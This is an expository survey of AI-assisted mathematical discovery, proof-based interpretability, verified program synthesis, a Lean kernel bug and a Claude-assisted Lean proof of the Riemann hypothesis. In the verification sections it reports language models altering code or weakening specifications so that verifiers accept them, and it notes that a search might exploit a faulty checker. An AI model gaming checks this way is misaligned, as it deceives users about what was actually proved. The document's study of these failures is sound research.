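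Small cases suggested that large hypercubes are very rare. For permutations of seven numbers, 93% of the intervals that rise by three inversions are hypercubes, but only 64 of the 313,063 that rise by nine are, and none that rise by ten. The group's own best construction had a d-invariant of 2n − 4 for even n and 2n − 5 for odd n.

The mathematicians first tried FunSearch, AlphaEvolve's predecessor, at a cost of about $10. Within half an hour, it found programs about as good as their own construction. One program scored 17 for n = 11 but only 13 for n = 13. A new search starting from this program raised the second score to 21 by changing `n//3` to `n//4` in one place. This change showed the mathematicians which number to vary by hand, and they found that fixing it at 3 gave a score of 2n − 5 for every n they tried.

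AlphaEvolve then had to find one program for all n, scored by its average d-invariant for n from 10 to 50. After several hours, the results still grew in proportion to n, but by the next morning it had a program whose results grew faster. The run tested 3,000 to 5,000 programs and cost about $70 in language-model output.

### From the program to a theorem

Nobody knew why the program did so well, and most of its code turned out not to matter. The code included an optimization routine that the group believes almost never ran, and a search through many recursive constructions that always returned the same one. The prompt had called for a construction based on ideas and understanding, but the score measured only the d-invariant.

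In the outputs, doubling n seemed to double the d-invariant and add n, which gives 1, 4, 12 and 32 for n = 2, 4, 8 and 16, or m·2^(m−1) for n = 2^m. Ellenberg noticed that the orderings also have a simple description when n is a power of two, according to Williamson's slides for *Can AI help us discover interesting mathematics?* (2026). The number at each position, counting from 0, is the position written in binary with its digits reversed. For n = 8, position 1 is 001, which becomes 100, or 4. The bottom ordering is 0, 4, 2, 6, 1, 5, 3, 7, and the top ordering is the same list backwards.

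| n | d-invariant of the group's earlier construction | d-invariant with reversed digits |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 12 | 12 |
| 16 | 28 | 32 |
| 32 | 60 | 80 |
| 1,024 | 2,044 | 5,120 |

The group had already found these two orderings for n = 8 but hadn't noticed the binary pattern.

We can see why the construction works by drawing an ordering as dots on an n × n board, with one dot in each row and column. For n = 8, we can divide the board into rectangles of eight squares in four ways: all 8×1, all 4×2, all 2×4 or all 1×8. In the bottom and top orderings, each of these rectangles contains exactly one dot. The mathematicians proved that this is also true of every ordering in the interval between them, and of no others.

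Joining the rectangles in pairs makes blocks of 16 squares, each containing two dots that either rise or fall from left to right. Exchanging the two dots' heights reverses their direction without changing the direction in any other block, so each block is an independent switch. The blocks can be 8×2, 4×4 or 2×8, and four of each shape cover the board, which gives 12 switches and a hypercube of dimension 12. For n = 2^m, there are m shapes with 2^(m−1) blocks each, so the dimension is m·2^(m−1) for every power of two, including those too large to test.

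No hypercube can be much larger. The 2^d corners of a d-dimensional hypercube are all different orderings of n = 2^m items, and there are fewer than n^n = 2^(m·2^m) orderings. So d is less than m·2^m, which is twice the dimension of the hypercubes already found. Mathematical Sciences Institutes' *A massive hypercube hidden in the Bruhat order found by AI* calls these hypercubes optimal, but the theorem doesn't rule out larger ones below this bound.

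Williamson compares the work to decompiling, or turning machine code back into something a person can read. The group took several days to understand the program and wrote the proofs themselves. It helped that they already suspected a large d-invariant would go with a large hypercube, and they checked for n = 8 and n = 16 that a related polynomial had the form a hypercube would produce.

The search had already produced clearer programs. In the logs, the group found some that reversed binary digits directly, but these did badly when n wasn't a power of two, and the final program didn't descend from them. Since the largest possible d-invariant never falls as n grows, the group could have scored a program at each n by its best result for any size up to n, which would have favoured the clearer programs. The orderings were also known in numerical integration, where people use them to spread sample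 points evenly, but the logs contained no references to that field.

This kind of success is unusual. In January 2026, Williamson knew of no other case in which AlphaEvolve had given a solution for every n, although Georgiev's group had reported a general construction for the Kakeya problem two months earlier. Ellenberg and colleagues think it is probably no coincidence that this program was readable, worked for all sizes and greatly improved on the previous best. If so, programs that contain a simple general idea may be the easiest to explain, and small improvements for a single size much harder.

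### Choosing a simple program to read

People can also choose a simpler program, which is easier to read. The FunSearch prompt for the hypercube problem asked for short code, while the AlphaEvolve prompt didn't, and the AlphaEvolve program had much more code that did nothing useful.

Wang, Kasenberg and colleagues (2026), in *Discovering Differences in Strategic Behavior between Humans and LLMs*, selected programs partly for simplicity. They had AlphaEvolve write programs that predict a player's next move in repeated games of rock-paper-scissors. The data came from 411 people and four language models playing 300-round games against 15 simple computer opponents. They scored each program on how well it predicted moves in games that hadn't been used to fit it, and on its Halstead effort. Halstead effort estimates how long a program takes to understand, based on how many operators and operands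 it contains and how many of those are different.

The researchers discarded every program for which a simpler one predicted at least as well. From the rest, they studied the simplest program whose prediction score was within 0.005 of the best, on a scale where random guessing scores about 0.333.

The chosen programs for people and for Gemini 2.5 Pro both learn which moves have worked and try to predict the opponent. The program for people counts how often the opponent has played each move. The one for Gemini counts how often each move follows another, and the one for GPT 5.1 uses a still larger table. Gemini and GPT 5.1 both won more often than people did, and the researchers suggest that this was because they kept more detailed models of their opponents. However, the program for people also takes the opponent's last move into account when it estimates which of its own moves work, so the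 difference is smaller than these counts suggest.

The researchers call these programs hypotheses, since a program can predict what players do without working the way they do. Suppose half of all players always repeat a winning move and the other half never do. A simple program could fit the combined data by repeating a winning move half the time, though no player does this. Many other programs predicted nearly as well, and a different tolerance or measure of simplicity might have led to a different choice. Finding out which program is right takes other evidence, and for language models the researchers propose examining the models' internal computations.

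The hypercube program didn't have this problem, because the mathematicians only had to explain its output. Once they had a proof, it didn't matter whether the program had arrived at the orderings in the same way.

Even simple programs can be hard to compare when a search produces dozens of them. For *EvoMaestro*, Liang, He and colleagues (2026) interviewed eight engineers and researchers about an evolutionary run of 50 programs. The interviewees said they couldn't tell from the code and scores what strategy each program used. One expert on the research team routinely pasted programs into ChatGPT to ask what the idea was. The team then built an interface that describes each program's strategy, and in a test with 12 people it improved their understanding of the run. But a language model writes these descriptions, so they can be wrong in the same way as comments in code.

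### Measuring understanding with proofs

The search for programs with explanations in the previous section needed a judge that wouldn't accept a false explanation. For small neural networks, a proof can partly fill that role. In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Gross and colleagues (2024) studied networks trained to output the largest of several numbers and proved lower bounds on their accuracy.

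The simplest proof is to run the network on every input. There are 64⁴ = 16,777,216 lists of four whole numbers from 0 to 63, and a computer can run the network on all of them to find its exact accuracy. But each additional number in the list multiplies the work by 64.

An explanation can shorten the proof. Suppose somebody finds that a network gives each number a weight, adds up the weights of repeated numbers and outputs the number with the highest total. If each number has more than three times the weight of the number below it, the network always outputs the largest, even when the next largest appears three times. Checking the weights takes only 63 comparisons.

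Suppose one comparison fails because 41 has only 1.5 times the weight of 40. The network then gives the wrong answer for lists such as 41, 40, 40, 7. The proof can still guarantee high accuracy by counting every doubtful list as wrong.

| Method of proof | Lists counted as wrong | Guaranteed accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Run every list | 484 | 99.997% |
| Use the weights, and reject lists whose largest number is 41 and that also contain 40 | 20,174 | 99.88% |
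| Use the weights, and reject all lists whose largest number is 41 | 285,935 | 98.3% |

The shorter proofs give looser bounds because they examine the exception less closely. A good explanation improves this trade-off by allowing a short proof to give a bound close to the true accuracy. An explanation that is wrong about the network won't support such a proof, however convincing it sounds. According to *Evaluating Explanations* (2025), the method therefore tests both accuracy and simplicity, the two qualities Flint wanted in an account. The computer receives the network's weights and the explanation, and returns a worst-case bound. Wu and others (2024) and Jaburi and others (2025) have also used the method.

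Gross and colleagues tried proofs about neural networks that relied on different amounts of understanding of how the networks work. They found preliminary evidence that more understanding makes shorter proofs possible, and that how tight a bound is can show how faithful an explanation is. But a loose bound doesn't prove that an explanation is wrong, because the person who wrote the proof may have used a good explanation badly. The networks had only one layer, and the proofs led to no qualitatively new insights about them.

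The main obstacle was small errors with no apparent structure. Suppose an explanation leaves out 100 small effects, each of which can shift the result by 0.1 in either direction. A proof has to allow for all of them pushing the same way, which adds up to 10. If their directions are random, the total is usually around 1. A network whose correct answer leads by 5 would hardly ever fail in that case, but the proof couldn't guarantee that its answer is correct. Gross and colleagues suggest replacing worst-case proofs with arguments about what typically happens.

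### Whether there is always an explanation

All these methods work only if there is an explanation to find. Ellenberg and colleagues still can't say why FunSearch's 512-point cap set is so large, and they think there may be no reason.

The mathematician Timothy Gowers has proposed that when an apparently outrageous coincidence happens in mathematics, there is a reason for it. For example, if 11% of the digits of π were 3s instead of the expected 10%, he would think someone could explain it, perhaps without a full proof. Eric Neyman's *A computational no-coincidence principle*, written for the Alignment Research Center, an AI safety research group, turns this idea into a precise conjecture about circuits.

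The conjecture concerns reversible circuits, which turn 3n bits into 3n bits in such a way that one can always recover the input from the output. The surprising property is that no input ending in n zeros gives an output ending in n zeros. There are 2^(2n) inputs that end in n zeros. If the circuit behaves like a random shuffle, each of them has a 1 in 2^n chance of giving such an output, so the chance that none does is

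(1 − 2^(−n))^(2^(2n)) ≈ e^(−2^n)

For n = 10, this probability is about 1 in 10^445. Some circuits do have the property for an obvious reason. For example, a circuit that flips every bit turns the zeros at the end into ones.

According to the *computational no-coincidence conjecture*, there is a fast checking algorithm that takes a circuit and a piece of advice, and that meets two conditions:

1. For every circuit with the property, some reasonably short advice makes the checker accept. "Reasonably short" means that its length grows no faster than some fixed power of the circuit's size.
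2. For 99% of random circuits, no advice makes it accept.

The advice serves as an explanation, but it can be weaker than a proof. For example, if a circuit leaves the first n bits alone and scrambles the rest with no visible pattern, only 2^n different cases matter, so the chance that it has the property rises to about 1/e, or 37%. Pointing out the untouched bits makes the property unsurprising without proving it. The checker may have to accept all such circuits, including those that lack the property.

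If the second condition covered every circuit without the property, any advice the checker accepted would be a proof that the circuit has the property. The conjecture would then be equivalent to NP = coNP, which most computer scientists believe is false. The Alignment Research Center also rejected an easier version, about circuits that always output 1, partly because a checker could ignore the advice and test a few random inputs.

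The research group wants to explain why a trained neural network does so much better than a random one. If the conjecture is false, the group may lose confidence that such explanations always exist and change its research direction. Even if the conjecture is true, the explanations may be hard to find, and the group doesn't expect people to be able to understand them.

The principle also doesn't imply that every success has a reason. Jacob Hilton, who has discussed the conjecture on the group's behalf, gives the example of the 1,024 possibilities that can be specified with 10 bits. If each has a 1% chance of happening, about ten will happen, and nobody should expect a reason for each. The same goes for programs that pass their tests by luck in a large search. A success needs an explanation only if it is too unlikely to be accounted for by the number of candidates.

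The conjecture appears to still be open. *Amplifying the computational no coincidence conjecture* proves that, under an extra assumption, a slightly weaker version implies much stronger ones. In *refuting NCP*, a personal research note from January 2025, awestover expects the principle to hold for many systems that are roughly compressible, but not in general. The Alignment Research Center suspects that the conjecture, if true, can't be proved from the standard axioms of mathematics, because nobody could rule out a circuit that has the property by chance.

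The group has since turned to a more practical question, according to *Low probability estimation*. It conjectures that an algorithm that uses a network's structure can estimate anything people can estimate by running the network on random inputs, and at least as well. It is studying this first in simple, untrained networks with random weights.

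## Producing a program together with its proof

A person or a computer can produce a program and its proof together, instead of finding the program first and looking for a proof afterwards. The oldest method starts from the proof.

### Extracting a program from a proof

Zohar Manna and Richard Waldinger treated program synthesis as theorem proving in *A Deductive Approach to Program Synthesis* (1980). The user supplies a complete specification, and the computer tries to prove that every allowed input has an output that satisfies the specification. If the proof shows how to obtain that output, and not just that one exists, the computer can turn the proof into a program.

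For squaring, the theorem is that for every whole number n from 0 upwards there is a number s equal to n². If the programming language can multiply, the proof takes one step, because s = n*n works. Suppose the language has no multiplication. The proof can then go by induction:

1. For n = 0, take s = 0.
2. Suppose s is the square of n. The square of n + 1 is n² + 2n + 1, so take s + n + n + 1.

Each step becomes a line of the program:

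```
square(0)   = 0
square(n+1) = square(n) + n + n + 1
```

The induction in the proof has become recursion in the program. The program adds up odd numbers, like the earlier loop whose correctness depended on the invariant s = i². Here nobody has to find the invariant separately, because the assumption in step 2 serves the same purpose.

A different proof of the same theorem gives a different program. The induction could go from k to 2k and 2k + 1, whose squares are 4k² and 4k² + 4k + 1. The program then halves its input at each step, so squaring a million takes 20 steps instead of a million.

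The drawback is that the computer now has to search for a proof, and choosing the right induction can be as hard as finding a loop invariant.

### Sending a proof with the code

A proof can also help someone who had no part in writing the program. In *Proof-Carrying Code* (1997), George Necula considered how to run code from a stranger safely, for instance a filter for network traffic that runs inside an operating system. The receiver publishes a safety policy, such as a rule about which parts of memory the code may read. The sender attaches a proof that the code obeys it. The receiver's computer then takes three steps:

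1. It works out, from the code and the policy, exactly what has to be proved.
2. It checks that the attached proof proves this.
3. If so, it runs the code without watching for violations.

The receiver doesn't have to trust the sender, the sender's compiler or the search that found the program. If somebody tampers with the code in transit, the proof will usually no longer be valid for it. If the proof is still valid, the altered code also obeys the policy. But proving that a filter obeys a policy about memory doesn't show that it selects the right traffic.

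This arrangement is practical because checking a proof is much easier than finding one. If a prover has ten possible moves at each step, there are 10^50 possible sequences of 50 steps. The checker receives just one of these sequences, along with any loop invariants, and checks its 50 steps. Rice's theorem doesn't rule this out, because the checker is allowed to reject a correct program if its proof is missing or faulty.

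### From a request to a checked program

Language models can now attempt every stage of this work, including the specification. Nair, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Type-checking*, divide it into generating a specification, code that satisfies it, and a proof. If a user asks for the largest number in a list, the process might go like this:

1. The model turns the request into a formal specification. The *precondition* limits the inputs, here to lists with at least one number. The *postcondition* limits the outputs. Here the output must be in the list, and nothing in the list may exceed it.
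2. The model writes the code, which starts with the first number and replaces it whenever it meets a larger one.
3. The model adds a loop invariant, that the number kept so far is in the list and no number read so far exceeds it.
4. A checker determines whether the invariant holds and whether the postcondition follows from it.
5. If the check fails, the model reads the error message, revises its work and tries again. If the invariant had left out that the number is in the list, for example, the checker would report that it couldn't prove that half of the postcondition.

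Dafny, a programming language with a built-in verifier, passes most of the fourth step to an SMT solver. In Lean, the model has to supply a proof, and a small part of Lean called the *kernel* checks every step of that proof.

Writing the invariants and other hints can take more work than writing the program. Fan, Tran and colleagues (2026), in *An Empirical Study of LLM-Generated Specifications for VeriFast*, describe a C function that appends a number to a linked list. Its 16 lines of code need 34 lines of hints before VeriFast, a verifier for C and other languages, accepts the function. They also cite an authorization engine at Amazon Web Services that took four expert person-years to verify.

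In one study, language models wrote the hints for 303 C functions, and VeriFast accepted 31.4% of the results. Of the errors analysed, 94% came from gaps in the models' knowledge of this kind of verifier, such as its syntax, rather than from general mistakes in logic. The best model tested was Gemini 2.5 Pro, so newer models may do better. The models changed what the code did in about 9% of cases, and changed the precondition or postcondition in about 8%. Either change can lead VeriFast to accept a proof of something the user didn't ask for.

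### Benchmark results

Three benchmarks test several stages of this process. *Verina* (2025) has 189 tasks in Lean. It scores code with tests, proofs with Lean's compiler, and specifications by comparing them with a reference version through both proof and testing. *CLEVER* (Thakur, Lee and colleagues, 2025) has 161 Lean problems in which a model must write a specification that matches a hidden one, then a program that provably satisfies it. *VeriContest* has 946 programming-contest problems in Rust.

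| Benchmark | Result | System |
|---|---|---|
| Verina | 72.6% of programs and 52.3% of specifications correct | OpenAI's o3 |
| CLEVER | 1 of 161 problems solved from start to finish | Claude 3.7 with a proof-search agent |
| VeriContest, a part with 687 problems | 5.51% solved from start to finish | GPT-5.5 |

The Verina figures come from Paper Notes' *VERINA*, a summary of the benchmark's paper. The CLEVER result topped Trishul Lab's *CLEVER Leaderboard* in May 2026. *Verified but Vacuous* (Vempaty, Sompalle and colleagues, 2026) cites the VeriContest figure from the benchmark's creators. o3 and Claude 3.7 date from early 2025, so the first two rows probably understate what current systems can do.

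Logical Intelligence (2026) announced in May that its coding agent, Aleph, had scored 100% on Verina and that the benchmark's creators had confirmed the score. This is the company's own account, which the creators still need to corroborate. The announcement also doesn't specify which of Verina's tasks the score covers. A perfect score for proving that programs meet given specifications would be impressive, but it wouldn't show that Aleph can write the right specification from a user's request.

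### A proof that accepts 0 as the maximum

Vempaty and colleagues use the task of finding the largest number in a list to show how a wrong program can pass verification. In Dafny, their example would look roughly like this:

```
predicate MaxCorrect(nums: seq<int>, result: int) {
  result >= 0
}

method Max(nums: seq<int>) returns (result: int)
  ensures MaxCorrect(nums, result)
{
  result := 0;
}
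```

The line that begins with `ensures` is the postcondition. It refers to a rule called `MaxCorrect`, which, despite its name, requires only that the output isn't negative. For the list [5, 3, 7], the method returns 0 instead of 7. Dafny correctly accepts the method because 0 is not negative.

Requiring the output to be in the list would rule out 0 here but allow 3. Requiring that nothing in the list exceed the output would rule out 3 but allow 100. Together, the two conditions allow only 7.

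A precondition can be wrong too. Nair and colleagues deliberately wrote a specification whose postcondition accepted every right output and rejected every wrong output in their tests, but whose precondition accepted none of the inputs the program was supposed to handle. A program has to satisfy the postcondition only for inputs that the precondition allows, so if the precondition is never true, any program meets the specification. This example shows that testing the postcondition alone can miss a faulty precondition, but not how often models write one.

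VeriContest uses Post2Exe to turn a postcondition into a runnable test and try it on correct and incorrect outputs. If these include the incorrect output 0 for the list [5, 3, 7], the weak postcondition accepts it, which reveals the error. Because Post2Exe checks the specification against examples, it has the same limits as testing a program.

### What "verified" covered in practice

Vempaty and colleagues reproduced a 2025 system by Li, Zetzsche and Somayyajula to see how much a verifier's approval can leave unchecked. A language model writes a program in Dafny, and the system translates it into Python once Dafny has accepted it. They had Claude Opus 4.7 attempt each of the 164 simple programming exercises in HumanEval ten times.

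Dafny accepted 1,625 of the 1,640 programs, or 99.1%. Only 5.3% of the accepted programs had any postcondition, and only 1.9% had one that referred to a separately defined specification. On two other sets of tasks, 2.7% and 2.3% of the accepted programs had a postcondition of this second kind.

If a program has no postcondition, Dafny still proves properties such as termination, but not that the output is right. Even so, 92.6% of all the programs passed HumanEval's tests, though only 77.4% passed a stricter version.

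The 1.9% figure doesn't measure how many programs have a meaningful proof, because a postcondition such as `ensures r == 2*x` can be complete without referring to a separate specification, and one that does refer to one may be as weak as `MaxCorrect`. The model may also have followed the worked example in the prompt, which the researchers copied from the original system. That example had no postcondition and listed expected outputs, which Dafny assumes rather than proves. The experiment shows that a 99.1% acceptance rate can mean little, but not how well Opus 4.7 would do if asked for a full specification.

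The same team's own system, VCG, rejects any component whose postcondition doesn't refer to the separate specification. The team tested it on two sets of Rust tasks.

| | MBPP-Rust | VeriContest, 687 problems |
|---|---|---|
| Attempts | 2,080 | 6,870 |
| Fully verified programs | 1,080 | 1,545 |
| Verified programs that failed hidden tests | 124 (11.48%) | 229 (14.82%) |

These failures could have come from a weak specification, a fault in the translation to Rust, or a mistake in the tests. The researchers didn't determine how many failures each one caused.

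On VeriContest, 1,316 verified programs passed the hidden tests, but only 535 of them also met the benchmark's requirements for the precondition and postcondition. The rest, about three-fifths, were proved correct against an inadequate specification. The 535 successes are 7.79% of all attempts, compared with 5.51% for GPT-5.5, but the two systems had different budgets and different chances to repair their mistakes.

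### Specifications copied from wrong code

A specification is most useful when the code might be wrong, but a model given the code while writing the specification may copy any error in it. Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM-Generated Formal Specifications Faithful to Their Requirements?*, give an example in which copying was harmless because the code was correct. The task is to count the cells in a diamond that starts as one cell and grows at each stage by adding all the neighbouring cells. The sizes are 1, 5, 13, 25 and so on, which the program computes as `2*n*(n-1)+1`.

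When GPT-5.5 was given only the code, it used the code's formula as the postcondition, and the verifier accepted it immediately. This proves only that the program returns what its formula gives. If the programmer had typed `2*n*(n+1)+1` by mistake, a postcondition copied from the code would also have passed, although the program would count 5 cells in the first diamond. When GPT-5.5 was also given the request, it defined each size in terms of the one before, which is closer to what the user had asked for. The verifier then failed because it couldn't find the proof by induction needed to get from that definition to the formula.

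The researchers tested this on 1,403 C programs that people had written for 500 programming-contest problems; 903 of the programs were wrong. Three language models received each request and program, without being told whether the program was correct, and wrote specifications for the Frama-C verifier. A specification faithful to the request should make a wrong program fail verification.

| For the 903 wrong programs | GPT-5.4-mini | GPT-5.5 | DeepSeek-v4-pro |
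|---|---|---|---|
| Specifications with valid syntax | 490 | 727 | 513 |
| Faithful to the request | 222 | 235 | 219 |
| Program passed because the specification matched its error | 48 | 27 | 36 |
| Program passed because the specification was too weak | 35 | 6 | 33 |

Most of the remaining specifications failed for some other reason or were too complicated to classify. In total, 185 of the 1,730 valid specifications let a wrong program pass, and 111 of those matched the program's error. The classification relied on test cases and agreed only moderately with human judgement. The researchers turned off the models' thinking mode, so the results may not reflect the models at their best.

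The overall rate of about 11% looks low partly because Frama-C rejected almost every complicated program, whether or not it was correct. With GPT-5.5's specifications, no wrong program with nested loops passed, but only 5 of the 172 correct ones did. For wrong programs with no loops or branches, where proofs are easiest, 29 of GPT-5.4-mini's 67 valid specifications let the error through.

Wang and colleagues then had the models work out the expected behaviour from the request alone before using the code, and revise the specification after each verification attempt. Across the three models, this raised the share of wrong programs that received a faithful specification from 25.0% to 29.5%. For GPT-5.5, the revisions reduced the number of faithful specifications from 256 to 251. Verification may fail because the code is wrong or because the specification is. If the code is wrong but the model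 revises the specification instead, it can change a good specification to fit bad code.

A specification in plain English is easier for people to review. *AfterVibe* (Paltenghi and Chandra, 2026) used a language model to extract such specifications from 72 coding sessions, and a second AI agent then tried to rebuild each program from its specification alone. The rebuilt programs scored 5.06 out of 6 on average, and revising the specifications raised this to 5.74. In one case, a specification of under 10,000 characters described a change of more than 100,000 characters. But the score depends partly on comparison with the original code, so a specification that reproduces an error in that code could still score well.

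### When the checker is wrong

A proof also gives no assurance if the checker accepts invalid proofs, as happened with Lean in July 2026. *Postmortem for Lean kernel soundness bug #14576*, by skybrian, quotes at length from an account of the incident by Leonardo de Moura, Lean's creator.

On 25 July, Ramana Kumar published a "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture, an open problem about a simple rule for generating numbers. He had made it with the help of AI, and Lean accepted it. The proof was invalid because Lean's kernel had skipped part of its check for one unusual kind of definition. Three days later, Kiran Gopinathan reduced the disproof to a short proof of `False`, a statement that is false by definition. Any statement follows from a false one, so a kernel that accepts this proof can be made to accept a proof of anything. The developers had a fix ready one hour after his report.

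De Moura described this as an error in the kernel's code, not in Lean's logic. The normal front end would have caught the faulty definition, so the definition had to be sent straight to the kernel, which a mathematician would be unlikely to do by accident.

The false proof also passed a week-old version of nanoda, an independent checker written in Rust. Nanoda performed the check that the kernel had skipped, but it had a different fault. De Moura concluded that a second checker is still worthwhile, since the proof had to exploit a separate fault in each, but that people need current versions of both checkers.

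Two checkers can also share a fault. Lean4lean had the same fault as the kernel because that part of it was adapted from the kernel's code. Lean's release notes describe a separate fault that made the kernel accept another false proof, which nanoda also accepted.

Language models make such faults easier to find. According to Lean's notes for version 4.32.1 (2026), Patrick Hulin found a different kernel fault with the help of GPT-5.6 Sol, and the developers fixed it on 22 July. Kumar couldn't rule out that his model had seen the public report about nanoda. A search that uses a proof checker as its scorer might exploit a fault in the checker, as evolutionary searches exploit weak scorers.

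The usual remedies are to add independent checkers and to check the checkers themselves more carefully. Lean's notes for version 4.32.2 (2026) promise investment in both. *Lean4Lean* (2024) proves parts of a Lean checker correct in Lean itself and reports a fault found during that work. Machine Logic's *Why is it all in the kernel?* questions how much of Lean is in the kernel, but acknowledges that Isabelle and many other proof assistants have had similar faults.

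### The proof of the Riemann hypothesis

Finding a proof in Lean is a form of program synthesis. Lean treats a statement as a type and a proof as an expression of that type, so the statement is a complete specification, and the kernel checks whether the expression meets it.

On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, published a Lean proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had produced with the company's model Claude in about six weeks. The hypothesis, which dates from 1859, is that every zero of the zeta function has real part ½, apart from the zeros at −2, −4, −6 and so on. The zeta function is closely related to the distribution of prime numbers.

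The specification is less in doubt here than it is for most programs. Mathlib, Lean's library of mathematics, already had a formal statement of the Riemann hypothesis, which Loeffler and Stoll (2025) described in *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean*. The Lean and Mathlib communities confirmed that Alpöge had proved exactly this statement, according to unwire.hk's *黎曼猜想證明獲 Lean 社群正式認證 Claude 協助破解 167 年數學難題* (2026). Mathematicians can read the statement and the definitions it uses, even if they can't read the proof.

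The proof has 17,374,215 lines in 175,187 files. Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, compiled all of them without errors and found that the proof uses only Lean's three standard axioms. HeadTopics' *リーマン予想の証明をClaudeと共同で完成、Leanで検証完了* reports that two independent checkers accepted it, nanoda in about 28 minutes and con-leche in just over 3. Lean4lean also accepted every file, although Sutherland had to raise a limit on computation for five of them.

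On 21 November, the two communities declared full confidence in the proof. Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results* calls this as close to confirmation as anyone can offer for now. The Clay Mathematics Institute, which offers a million dollars for a solution, still listed the problem as unsolved on 22 November. Its rules require publication, a wait of at least two years and general acceptance by mathematicians.

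Reading the proof at one line a second without a break would take 201 days. Daniel Litt, a mathematician at the University of Toronto, considers it "exceedingly likely to be correct" but says no human understands it yet, according to ENTER.CO's *Claude ayudó a probar la hipótesis de Riemann*. Alpöge himself says he doesn't fully understand some of the methods, which come from outside his field.

Mathematicians who trust the checkers can already use the result. Many published theorems assume the Riemann hypothesis, and a correct proof removes that assumption even if nobody understands it. But the checkers don't identify the ideas that make the proof work, or the parts a shorter proof could leave out. Techno-Science's *An AI solves the Riemann hypothesis* reports that researchers are trying to turn the code into explanations specialists can follow, and Michael Rubinstein of the University of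 Waterloo has published a first draft of one.

The proof also covers a more general version of the hypothesis, for a family of functions called Dirichlet L-functions, but not for every kind of L-function. Mathematicians will have to understand the proof's methods before they can find out whether the same methods would work for the other kinds.
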